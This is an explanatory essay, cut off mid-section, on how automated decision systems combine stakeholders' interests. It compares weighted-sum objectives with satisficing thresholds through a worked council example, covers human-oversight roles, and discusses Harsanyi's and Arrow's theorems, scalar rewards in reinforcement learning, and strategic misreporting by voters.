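# Optimising one objective or satisficing: automated decisions that affect many stakeholders

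## Objective functions, thresholds and stakeholders

An automated decision system is software that makes all or most of a decision by applying rules to data. Programmers may write the rules by hand, or a machine-learning program may derive them from past cases. Public agencies use such systems to assess benefit claims, banks use them to approve loans, and social networks use them to order what each user sees. Most of these decisions affect several people or groups who want different things. Each of them is a stakeholder, even if they have no say in the decision. A small child, for example, has a stake in where the council puts a playground. The system's designer has to decide whether it should maximise something for all these people and, if so, what.

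Suppose a council can afford only one of four equally expensive plans for its local services. The plans affect two neighbourhoods, North and South, and the council's analysts have scored each plan from 0 to 100 for how well it serves the residents of each neighbourhood. Plan A is excellent for North and nearly useless for South, and plan B is the reverse. Plans C and D each serve both neighbourhoods equally well.

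| Plan | Score for North | Score for South | Sum of the scores | At least 40 in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 110 | No |
| B | 10 | 100 | 110 | No |
| C | 50 | 50 | 100 | Yes |
| D | 40 | 40 | 80 | Yes |

The last two columns belong to two different rules for choosing, and no plan succeeds under both.

### Options, constraints and scores

Each plan is an option. A constraint is a condition, such as a budget or a legal duty, that an option has to meet before anyone compares it with the rest. If a fifth plan cost more than the council has, the council would rule it out without comparing it with the other four.

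Real sets of options are seldom this small. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for decisions with several objectives, gives the example of the Nile, where Ethiopia's construction of a large dam has raised tensions with Egypt and Sudan downstream. Each option is a schedule of monthly water releases from four reservoirs over twenty years. The objectives include keeping the water shortfall in Egypt and Sudan small and generating as much hydroelectric power as possible in Egypt and Ethiopia. Egypt has a stake in both, so even a single stakeholder may need more than one score.

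Before a stakeholder's interest can be scored, someone must turn it into something measurable. For people who want less pollution, Osika and colleagues suggest the density of fine particles in the air or an air quality index. Such a quantity is a proxy for what people care about.

Someone must then decide how much each level of a criterion is worth. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) gives the example of a fictional crisis response service. Raising its capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points to its score, but raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10, because by then the service can already handle most of what it needs to. The ends of the scale are also arbitrary, since 0 marks the worst level under consideration and need not mean "no benefit". We can therefore compare differences between scores,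 but not their ratios. North gains more from a move from C to A (50 points) than from a move from D to C (10 points), but this doesn't mean that A is twice as good for North as C.

### Adding the scores up

An objective function is a rule that gives each option one number, so that the system can choose the option with the highest. Choosing this way is single-objective optimisation, even where the one number blends many interests. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) lists the weighted sum among the most common forms:

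V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Each v is a score, and each w is the fixed weight on that score. Analysts usually choose weights that add up to 1. With a weight of one half on each neighbourhood, plans A and B total 55, C totals 50 and D totals 40. The table gives the unweighted totals, which are twice as large and rank the plans in the same order. A and B tie, so the council would need a coin toss or another rule to choose between them. Either plan scores only 10 for one of the neighbourhoods. If the council moves from C to A, South loses 40 points and North gains 50, but only the net gain of 10 affects the sum. The Government Analysis Function calls methods of this kind compensatory, because a good result on one criterion can make up for a poor result on another.

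The weights given to the criteria can determine which option ranks first. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the UK Treasury's Green Book on appraising public spending, works through an example with four options and four criteria. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent, the leading option scores 85 and the runner-up 78.5. If the weights change to 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent while the options' scores on each criterion stay the same, the runner-up moves ahead by 83 to 82.5.

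The same supplement warns analysts against weighting a criterion by how important it sounds. Safety matters a great deal to a family buying a car, but if all the cars under review are about equally safe, safety does little to separate them and should carry a low weight. Analysts should ask how much the gap between the worst and best options on that criterion matters, a method called swing weighting.

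Criteria measured in different units are also hard to combine. Kilometres and calls per hour cannot be added until someone rescales them, and *Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with the IMAP-IGS Preference-Guided Metaheuristic Framework* (2026) describes that rescaling as often arbitrary and the results as sensitive to it. If a score of 100 means "the best option on the list", adding one unusually good option pushes the other scores on that criterion closer together, and the ranking of the old options can change even if the weights stay the same. The same paper accepts that a single objective may be adequate when stakeholders only want a low value of some physical quantity.

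Commercial systems do the same arithmetic much faster. Instagram's feed, the case study in *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), scores a few hundred candidate posts per request in the later stage of its ranking. The score comes from what the paper calls a value model, which is essentially a weighted sum of predictions about how the viewer will engage with a post, such as by liking it, though the deployed version also multiplies some groups of terms together. British civil servants are supposed to get their weights from stakeholders in a workshop. Instagram uses an automated search to tune the weights against a few headline metrics, so people influence the weights indirectly, by choosing those metrics.

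### Dominance and the Pareto front

Some plans can be compared without weights. Plan C is better than plan D for both North and South, so C dominates D. One option dominates another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Nothing on the council's list dominates A, B or C, because switching between any two of them leaves one neighbourhood worse off. These three plans make up the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates.

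If the plans cost the same, as assumed, and the two scores cover everything else the council cares about, it loses nothing by crossing out D. The Government Analysis Function advises against eliminating dominated options while cost remains outside the scores. D, for example, might score worse than another plan but cost half as much.

*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions* points out that the front displays the possible compromises but does not select one, so choosing takes a separate step. Councillors can talk through three plans. With five objectives, however, the set can run to hundreds of options, according to Osika and colleagues, and people may find the trade-offs overwhelming with only three or four objectives. This is a fair reason to want a single number.

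The same survey describes the drawbacks of using a single number. A suitable formula is hard to find and may rest on simplifying assumptions, such as that the objectives add up. If a new objective appears later, someone has to rebuild the formula. The single number also leaves out information. A councillor who sees only that A scores 55 and C scores 50 cannot tell that A leaves South with 10.

### Setting a minimum

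A threshold, or aspiration level, is the lowest score that a stakeholder finds acceptable. Suppose the minimum is 40 in each neighbourhood. Plan A fails in South and plan B fails in North. Plan C passes, and plan D passes with no margin. Choosing a plan that meets every minimum, without looking for the best one, is called satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon.

This rule never adds North's points to South's, so a surplus in one place cannot make up for a shortfall in the other. It also gives no credit for scoring above 40, so D is acceptable alongside C even though C dominates it. The council still has to choose between these two acceptable plans. It could take whichever plan it examined first, hold a vote, or check for dominance and drop D.

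Formally, a threshold is a constraint on a score. One can also write it as an objective function that gives 1 to C and D and 0 to A and B. Maximising that function gives the same result as applying the threshold, because C and D still tie. The two rules in the table differ in that the weighted sum measures total benefit, while the threshold rule checks whether each neighbourhood has enough.

Many procedures combine thresholds with optimisation. The Government Analysis Function suggests setting an absolute minimum for each criterion, partly to address the problem of high scores on one criterion compensating for low scores on another. Analysts remove the options that fall short before adding up any scores. In the Green Book supplement, officials first rate each choice red, amber or green against a list of critical success factors and discard anything red. If one combination is green throughout,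 it becomes the preferred way forward. Officials use weights and a ranked list only when no choice dominates.

### Where human judgement enters

Software can apply any of these rules in a fraction of a second. People can exercise judgement when they set the objective or the thresholds, when they decide each case, and when they review or override the results.

Somebody has to choose equal weights for North and South, or the figure of 40. MoveTheNeedle.news, in *UN smart city AI toolbox puts people in charge of public decisions* (2026), gives the example of software that recommends which roads a city should repair first. Inspection data can show which surfaces are damaged, but dividing a limited maintenance budget also involves public priorities. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe this kind of control as anticipatory. People set the limits within which a system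 may act, watch how it behaves, and revise the limits. They assess whether the range of permitted decisions is right rather than reviewing each decision as it happens. If nobody can revisit the limits once the system is running, Baum and Laux count the choice of limits as ordinary design.

When a person decides each case, no decision takes effect until that person acts. The council's software might list the four plans with their scores, but none would take effect until councillors voted. Baum and Laux compare a person in this position to a gate. Even a routine signature counts if the decision cannot take effect without it.

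Where a person only reviews, the system's choice goes ahead unless someone steps in. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. To override the system is to replace its output with a different decision. A gate and a switch can look alike in practice. A system with a gate acts once the operator approves, while a system with a switch gives the operator a short time to object and then acts. If the operator is away, the first system waits and the second goes ahead.

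People can also review decisions afterwards, through daily logs or a weekly audit, which is too late to change those decisions but not later ones. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) illustrate the range of review with examples from radiology. A radiologist may correct an error in one patient's AI-generated report. A system designer may notice the model's accuracy drifting over many patients and retrain it. They also distinguish people who do a task with an AI system from people who oversee it. A clinician who reads a brain scan flagged by the software is doing the task, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is overseeing it.

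A single machine can involve people at all three places. Baum and Laux imagine a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes and picks its own route unless the passenger objects. In an emergency, the car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person can adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand.

Terms for human oversight are not settled. "Human in the loop" usually means that a person decides, or can change, the outcome of an individual case. Baum and Laux use the phrase only for the gate and call the switch "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds people "over the loop", who set objectives and review aggregate performance. This works for large numbers of decisions, but harm to individuals is discovered late. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) instead classifies oversight by whether it happens at design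 time, run time or inspection time. What the law counts as human involvement is a separate question.

All of this applies to systems that contain no AI and optimise nothing. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU authority, also treats software that follows predefined rules as automated decision-making. A benefits office, for example, might use software that awards points for low income and for dependent children, and pays every claimant who reaches a cut-off. The software calculates scores but does not search for the highest one. Officials still have to choose the points and the cut-off, and decide whether a caseworker signs each award and who can reverse a refusal. The EDPS gives a conflict between a claimant's income records and their declared income as a case in which the system should alert a human operator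 and, where necessary, hand over control.

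## Can one number stand for many interests?

The two rules in the council's table give different results because one adds the neighbourhoods' scores together and the other keeps them separate. Designers who add scores usually do so because a ranked list is convenient. The economist John Harsanyi gave a better reason in 1955, when he proved that any decision-maker who satisfies a few plausible conditions will rank options by a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities, even if it was not designed to add them.

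### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as an even chance of plan A or plan B. Harsanyi made four assumptions about how the stakeholders and the system compare prospects.

Harsanyi's first assumption was that each stakeholder follows expected utility theory, which rests on four axioms set out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025). Completeness means that a person can compare any two prospects. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Independence means that if X is better than Y, adding the same chance of some third prospect to both does not change which is better. Continuity means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than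 Y and another is worse.

If a person's ranking satisfies all four, we can give every outcome a utility so that the person ranks prospects by expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. These utilities come from the risks the person would accept. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, and we set the utilities of these at 1 and 0. If a strawberry is exactly as good to them as an even chance of a banana or a coconut, its utility is one half.

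Harsanyi assumed that the system satisfies the same axioms and that everyone, including the system, uses the same probabilities. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) restates the theorem for AI agents that serve several people. He notes that the assumption of shared probabilities is implicit and that the theorem fails when people's beliefs differ.

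The remaining assumption, Pareto indifference, is that if every stakeholder is indifferent between two prospects, the system is too. This stops the system from having preferences that no stakeholder shares.

From these assumptions it follows that

V = c + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

V is the system's utility, each v is one stakeholder's utility, and each w is a fixed weight. The constant c does not affect the ranking.

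Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the proof is short enough to illustrate with plan A, which gives North 100 and South 10. We can treat the scores as utilities, write the plan as (100, 10), and set the system's value at 0 when both neighbourhoods score 0.

Now compare two coin tosses. One gives (100, 10) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other gives (100, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails. Under either toss, North has an even chance of 100 or 0, and South has an even chance of 10 or 0. Both neighbourhoods are therefore indifferent between the tosses, and so is the system. Since the system ranks prospects by expected utility,

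V(100, 10) + V(0, 0) = V(100, 0) + V(0, 10).

V(0, 0) is zero, so the value of plan A is the sum of a part for North, V(100, 0), and a part for South, V(0, 10). On South's scale, a guaranteed 10 is as good as a 10 per cent chance of 100 with 0 otherwise. North has 0 either way, so the system is again indifferent between the two, and V(0, 10) is one tenth of V(0, 100). If w₁ is a hundredth of V(100, 0) and w₂ is a hundredth of V(0, 100), plan A is worth 100w₁ + 10w₂. The same steps work for any other pair of scores.

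The proof uses combinations such as (100, 0) that no plan on the council's list offers. Harsanyi assumed, without saying so, that outcomes could be freely recombined in this way. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the theorem holds without this assumption, but the mathematics is harder and more than one set of weights may fit.

None of the assumptions refers to adding people's interests together. A designer who objects to the weighted sum therefore has to say which assumption they reject, and each looks reasonable on its own.

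### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem gives the form of the objective but not the weights. A weight of 0.9 on North and 0.1 on South satisfies every assumption, and so does the reverse. Utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest total well-being. Greaves accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of this view.

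The weights can be zero or negative. A system that subtracts South's utility from North's satisfies Pareto indifference, because it is indifferent between two prospects whenever both neighbourhoods are. It would choose plan A partly because A is bad for South. Pitis assumes only Pareto indifference so that a system can count a sociopath's preferences against an option. To guarantee positive weights, we need the stronger assumption that the system ranks one prospect above another whenever the first is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

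Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined a sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of taking any resident's place, along with that resident's tastes. If the two neighbourhoods have equal populations, the observer expects 55 from plan A and 50 from plan C, and so prefers A. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people in a similar position would choose the option with the best result for the worst-off, which here is C. Greaves points out that Rawls had to depart from standard decision theory to get that answer.

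Equal weights also mean little until we can compare one person's utility with another's. The ends of a utility scale are arbitrary. If analysts scored South from 0 to 200 instead of 0 to 100, its residents' preferences would stay the same, but South would count for twice as much in an unweighted sum. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing people's gains in utility, which we must do to add utilities, from comparing their levels of utility, which we must do to find the worst-off person.

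He thought people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. They make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he didn't think this made the comparisons meaningless. Many welfare economists are more sceptical. According to *Interpretations of Stakeholder Theory*, on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, they treat these comparisons as a planner's value judgements. On this view, saying that Jones gets ten times as much utility from a hot meal as Smith gets from a game of golf means that we ought to trade meals for Jones against games for Smith at ten to one. The weights are then a policy choice, which data about Jones and Smith can't determine.

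The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. Harsanyi's utilities describe which gambles a person would take, so their sum need not be a sum of well-being. Suppose the council's scores measure well-being, but residents dislike risk, so that their utility is the square root of their score. Total utility is then about 13.2 for plan A (10 for North and 3.2 for South) and about 14.1 for plan C. The sum of utilities favours C, although the sum of well-being favours A. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with both rankings, because it includes no assumption about how utility relates to well-being.

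Harsanyi dismissed Sen's objection as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" for avoiding the word utilitarian. Greaves thinks he missed Sen's point but was right to resist it. In her view, nobody before decision theory had a precise way to say that one gain in well-being was twice as large as another, and Harsanyi's utilities provided one, so he could not have confused them with an already established quantity.

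A designer can't cite the theorem to justify adding up just any scores, whichever side is right about the word "well-being". Instagram adds up predictions of how people will engage with posts, and a prediction that someone will press "like" is not a utility. Scores from a planning workshop may not be utilities either, unless somebody has asked the participants about risk.

### Jensen's argument about firms

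Business scholars have had a similar dispute about companies. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, Jensen (2001) argued that it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension, so purposeful behaviour requires a single objective. A manager told to maximise both profits and wages has no guidance on what to do when raising one lowers the other. Jensen wanted each firm to maximise its total market value. He argued that social welfare is greatest when every firm does this, provided there are no monopolies or externalities (costs or benefits to outsiders, such as pollution).

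The logical part of this argument applies to the council. "Maximise both North's score and South's score" rules out D, because C is better for both, but gives no way to choose among A, B and C. But this doesn't show that the single objective should be market value. A weighted sum of everyone's utilities is also a single objective, and a benefits office has no market value to maximise.

Some writers on stakeholder theory, which holds that a company should serve everyone it affects, accept Jensen's demand for a definite objective. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Getting Serious About Stakeholders* (2024) calls for a utility function with several variables, applied consistently, because otherwise a company will make inconsistent decisions based on intuition. Miller (2025) is harsher in *Stakeholder Theory and the Challenge of Welfare Economics*, arguing that "best for all stakeholders" has no clear meaning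 without tools from welfare economics, and that stakeholder theorists have not begun to adopt them. These tools would be comparable to discounted cash flows and the other tools of financial economics that company directors now use to weigh money now against money later, where they once relied on intuition.

Other stakeholder theorists reject the demand for a single objective. In *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”*, Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004) reply to Sundaram and Inkpen, who had defended shareholder value partly by arguing that several objectives make a firm hard to govern. Freeman and colleagues argue that a single objective makes management difficult. Managers can't calculate how hiring a human resources director in Omaha will affect Friday's share price, and a measure based on such a calculation hides the uncertainty. A manager whose only duty is to make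 money for shareholders may also find it easier to excuse harm to workers and suppliers. The three also argue that conflicts between stakeholders' interests are often exaggerated, because stakeholders will leave a business that doesn't benefit them.

Sundaram and Inkpen (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”: A Reply*, answered that their critics had offered no alternative theory that evidence could support. Mitchell (2017), in *Managing and Accounting for Multiple Stakeholders*, later described one possible mechanism, in which managers act as intermediaries in a market inside the firm where stakeholders bargain over what the firm should do. Mitchell also cited research suggesting that people routinely act on several values without reducing them to one.

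Freeman and colleagues argue well against chasing the share price, but their objection is to a poor measure and does not refute Jensen's logic. Bargaining avoids that logic, because people can agree on a plan without agreeing on an objective. It helps less when software has to rank thousands of cases overnight, because somebody must first turn the bargain into a rule. But the rule need not maximise anything. "Keep both neighbourhoods at 40 or above" is a clear instruction, and Jensen's argument applies only to people who are trying to maximise.

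### Scalar rewards and plan C

Computer scientists have had a similar debate about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward it receives as it acts. In *Reward Is Enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including language and social intelligence. They held that a scalar reward, meaning a single number, could represent many kinds of goal, including "weighted combinations of objectives".

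Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that a scalar can hold a weighted combination. Their objection is that some good compromises cannot win under any weights. Plan C is one of them. Put a weight of w on North and 1 − w on South, with w between 0 and 1. The totals are:

- Plan A: 100w + 10(1 − w) = 10 + 90w
- Plan B: 10w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 90w
- Plan C: 50w + 50(1 − w) = 50
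- Plan D: 40w + 40(1 − w) = 40

The totals for A and B always add up to 110, so at least one of them is 55 or more. C's total is always 50, so it never wins. Allowing negative weights doesn't make C win either. If the two weights add up to less than zero, D beats C, and if they add up to zero, C and D tie.

On a graph with North's score on one axis and South's on the other, a straight line from A to B passes through (55, 55). C lies below this line, in a dent in the Pareto front, and a weighted sum can never single out a point in a dent. If C scored 60 in both neighbourhoods, it would lie above the line and win with any weight on North between about 45 and 55 per cent. Designers who tune weights by trial and error could therefore try every possible setting without the system ever choosing C, and might conclude that no such compromise exists.

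The problem comes from adding the scores, and other single numbers do select C. The score of the worse-off neighbourhood is 10 for A and B, 50 for C and 40 for D. The product of the two scores is 1,000 for A and B, 2,500 for C and 1,600 for D. A system that maximises either of these numbers is still optimising a single objective.

Both rules have weaknesses. Ranking plans by the worst-off score ignores everyone else, so a plan that gives both neighbourhoods 51 would rank above one that gives North 100 and South 50. The product depends on where the scale starts. If analysts added 200 points to every score, plan A would come to 300 × 210 = 63,000 and plan C to 250 × 250 = 62,500, so A would beat C. The product rule therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as the service each neighbourhood would have if the council did nothing, and not just the worst level under consideration. Under a weighted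 sum, by contrast, adding the same number to every score never changes the ranking.

Vamplew and colleagues also say that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which a second criterion matters only when options tie on the first. This is true when scores can take any value in a continuous range, but not when they are whole numbers from 0 to 100. In that case, 101 × North + South gives the same ranking as "North first, then South", because 100 extra points for South cannot make up for one point lost for North.

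Their practical argument for keeping the scores separate is stronger. A program that has learned only from a blended reward has no record of what each neighbourhood gained from each action. If the council later changes the weights, a program that has tracked both scores can adapt much faster, though it still needs a rule for turning two scores into one choice.

### Fair chances and fair outcomes

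Instead of choosing C, the council could toss a coin between A and B. Each neighbourhood would then have an even chance of scoring 100 or 10, so its expected score would be 55. If the scores are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, both neighbourhoods would prefer the toss to the certain 50 they would get from C. The table shows how four objectives rate the choices. Plan B has the same figures as A.

| Objective | Plan A | Plan C | Coin toss between A and B |
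|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 55 | 50 | 55 |
| Lower of the two final scores | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Product of the two final scores | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Lower of the two expected scores | 10 | 50 | 55 |

A council that compares final scores, using either the lower score or the product of the two, will choose C even though every stakeholder would prefer the toss. A more sophisticated formula would not avoid this problem. Pitis explains that if the rule for combining utilities is not linear, the stakeholders' numbers and the system's numbers can't all be expected utilities.

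The council could use expected scores instead, as in the last row. It would then choose the toss, and both neighbourhoods would be pleased. But this breaks the independence axiom. Under expected utility theory, a gamble between two equally good options is exactly as good as either, yet the council would rate A and B at 10 each and the toss at 55.

The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. If two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, it seems fairer to toss a coin than to hand it to one of them. Either way, one person gets it and the other gets nothing, so a theory based only on the value of final outcomes can't explain why the toss is better. In the first row of the table, for example, A and the toss both score 55. Diamond concluded that independence may be a sound rule for one person's choices but not for society's, because people also care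 about how a decision is made.

The toss is fair in that both neighbourhoods have the same prospects before the coin lands, but its outcome is very unequal because one neighbourhood is sure to end up with 10. Plan C has a fair outcome. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for prospects, since everyone may prefer a gamble that is certain to leave them unequal.

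Fairness in chances also gives the council a reason to toss the coin again after every result. Suppose the coin lands in favour of North. The lower of the two expected scores is now 10 under Plan A, but would be 55 with a fresh toss, so tossing again does better on the same objective. To avoid tossing indefinitely, the council has to commit in advance to accepting the first result.

How much the neighbourhoods give up by choosing C depends on how residents feel about risk. If their utility is the square root of their score, the toss gives each neighbourhood an expected utility of about 6.6, while C gives each about 7.1. Both then prefer C, and the conflict disappears. How often the decision comes up also matters. A council that chose between A and B every year could alternate, and each neighbourhood would average 55. That may be acceptable for street festivals, but probably not for a clinic,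 since a good year doesn't make up for a year without a doctor.

### What a Markovian reward can express

The same distinction limits what a reinforcement-learning system can learn to do. Its reward is usually Markovian. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines a Markovian reward as one that depends only on the most recent situation, the action taken in it and the situation that follows. The system looks for a policy, a rule for acting in each situation, with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less.

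Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that a single Markovian reward can reproduce the way a criterion based on several rewards ranks policies only if that criterion is equivalent to a weighted sum of the rewards' expected totals. Maximising the lowest expected total does not generally meet this condition, and neither does requiring every expected total to reach a minimum.

The coin toss shows why. Suppose the council wants a program to maximise the lower of the two expected scores, so that the toss ranks above both A and B. Whatever rewards the council attaches to A and B, the expected reward from the toss is their average, which can't be higher than both. At best, the council can reward A and B equally, which gives all three options the same expected reward. The same argument applies if the council requires an expected score of at least 40 in each neighbourhood. The toss meets that minimum in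 both, while A and B each fail in one, but no choice of rewards can rank the toss above both.

A Markovian reward can express a preference for fair outcomes in a single decision. The council could set the reward at 50 for C, 40 for D and 10 for A or B, and the program would learn to choose C. This stops working over several decisions. Suppose the council chooses once a year for two years and cares about the lower of the two neighbourhoods' totals. Choosing A and then B gives each neighbourhood 110, while choosing C twice gives each 100. A reward equal to each year's lower score would total 20 for alternating and 100 for repeating C, so the program would learn the worse policy. The second year's reward has to depend on which neighbourhood did well in the first. Designers can do this by including the running totals in the program's description of its situation, but that gives it many more situations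 to learn about.

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. Some can express everything a Markovian reward can and much more. They suspect that the most expressive ones are too hard to optimise in general, and they found none that was both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

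## Stakeholders who differ in rankings, beliefs and time preference

Harsanyi's theorem leads to a weighted sum only if stakeholders have utilities that the system can use and agree on the probabilities. These conditions often fail. Residents may know which plan they prefer but not by how much, or they may disagree about how likely a flood is. When a system makes decisions over months or years, residents may also differ in how much they care about later results. These disagreements cause different problems for a single objective, and some are much easier to repair than others.

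### A voting cycle

Suppose the council owns an empty building, and three groups of equal size rank the possible uses for it.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | Clinic | Library | Gym |
| Parents | Library | Gym | Clinic |
| Students | Gym | Clinic | Library |

The council could compare the options two at a time and go with the majority. The clinic beats the library because pensioners and students prefer it. The library beats the gym with the support of pensioners and parents. But the gym beats the clinic with the support of parents and students. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

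No objective function can reproduce these results, because it would have to score the clinic above the library, the library above the gym, and the gym above the clinic.

A knockout contest would produce a winner, but whoever set the order of the votes could choose which option won. If the clinic faces the library first, the clinic goes through and loses to the gym. If the library faces the gym first, the library goes through and loses to the clinic. If the gym faces the clinic first, the gym goes through and loses to the library.

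### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one way to combine rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
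- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is nobody whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and more than one person. Majority voting fails the social ordering condition, as the cycle shows. Not every disagreement ends in a cycle. If pensioners and students had the same ranking, majority voting would reproduce it, but a designer who writes the rule before knowing the rankings can't count on that. Pitis notes that Arrow's theorem is also relevant to machine-learning systems that learn from people's preferences between options instead of from rewards.

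Independence is the least obvious condition. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking, violates it. Suppose the list also includes a theatre and the groups now have different opinions. Pensioners rank the options clinic, library, gym, theatre. Parents and students both rank them library, clinic, gym, theatre. With four points for first place and one for last, the library beats the clinic by 11 points to 10. If pensioners move the library from second place to last, its total falls to 9 and the clinic wins, even though every group still ranks the clinic and the library in the same order.

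Some critics think independence is too strict, because people's views on a third option can be relevant to a choice between two others. Dropping the condition permits rules such as the Borda count, but it also lets the pensioners change the winner by ranking the library lower.

### Why comparable intensities help

Arrow worked only with rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Suppose the groups in the original cycle can score the options on a shared scale.

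| Group | Clinic | Library | Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Parents | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Students | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Sum | 150 | 120 | 190 |

The three rankings are the same as before, but the sums can't form a cycle, and the gym comes first. Adding scores also respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. It satisfies independence if we restate the condition in terms of scores, because the totals for the clinic and the gym don't depend on anyone's score for the library. This requires a scale that keeps its meaning when we add or remove an option.

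The scores must also be comparable between groups. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if we measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another without comparing those strengths between people. Suppose nobody can say whether 100 points for a pensioner are worth as much as 100 points for a student. Tripling the pensioners' scores then leaves the information unchanged, but the clinic now wins with 350 points, against 190 for the gym and 160 for the library. A rule that does not depend on arbitrary choices of scale must give the same answer in both cases. If the rule also satisfies independence, it can compare two options using only each group's scores for those two. Rescaling can make the gap between those scores as large or small as we like, so the rule can use only which option each group prefers, and Arrow's theorem applies.

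Scores therefore help only if somebody is willing to compare one person's gains with another's, as Harsanyi was. Some decisions don't need such comparisons. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces a ranking if the options lie along a line, each voter likes options less the further they lie to either side of a favourite point, and the number of voters is odd. Opening hours have a natural order of this kind, unlike a choice between a clinic, a library and a gym. If the three groups want the library to open for 20, 30 and 40 hours a week, a majority prefers 30 hours to either alternative.

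People could also give each option a grade, such as good, acceptable or poor, and the council could rank the options by their median grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this satisfies Arrow's conditions once we rewrite them for grades, but a similar impossibility result applies if people have very different standards for each grade.

A threshold amounts to a scale with two grades, acceptable and unacceptable. Ranking every option that all groups accept above every option that some group rejects also satisfies the rewritten conditions, but it leaves many ties, such as the one between plans C and D. A group that accepts very few options can also block almost all of them, whether its needs are real or exaggerated.

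### Gains from misreporting

Pensioners can exploit the table of scores by exaggerating. If they score the library at 100 instead of their true 20, its total rises from 120 to 200 and beats the gym's 190. The council then chooses the library over the gym, which pensioners value at 0, even though the gym has the higher total when every group scores honestly.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that under any voting system that doesn't use chance, some voter will sometimes do better by misrepresenting their preferences, unless the system has a dictator or allows only two possible outcomes. Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently, and it is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Gibbard derived it from a more general theorem about games, in which players may choose any action, not just submit a ranking. Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* explains that the general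 theorem also applies to voting systems that use grades. Using comparable scores therefore avoids Arrow's problem, but voters can still gain by misrepresenting their preferences.

Borda reportedly answered complaints about strategic voting by saying his scheme was for honest people. Medieval advocates of the same method recommended that voters first swear an oath to tell the truth. For library opening hours, a more dependable remedy is for the council to adopt the median request. The group that wants 20 hours then gains nothing by asking for zero, because the median stays at 30. The council could also draw one group by lot and let it choose, which would give nobody a reason to lie but would ignore everyone else.

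### Different beliefs

Stakeholders who report their utilities honestly may still disagree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see a green one.

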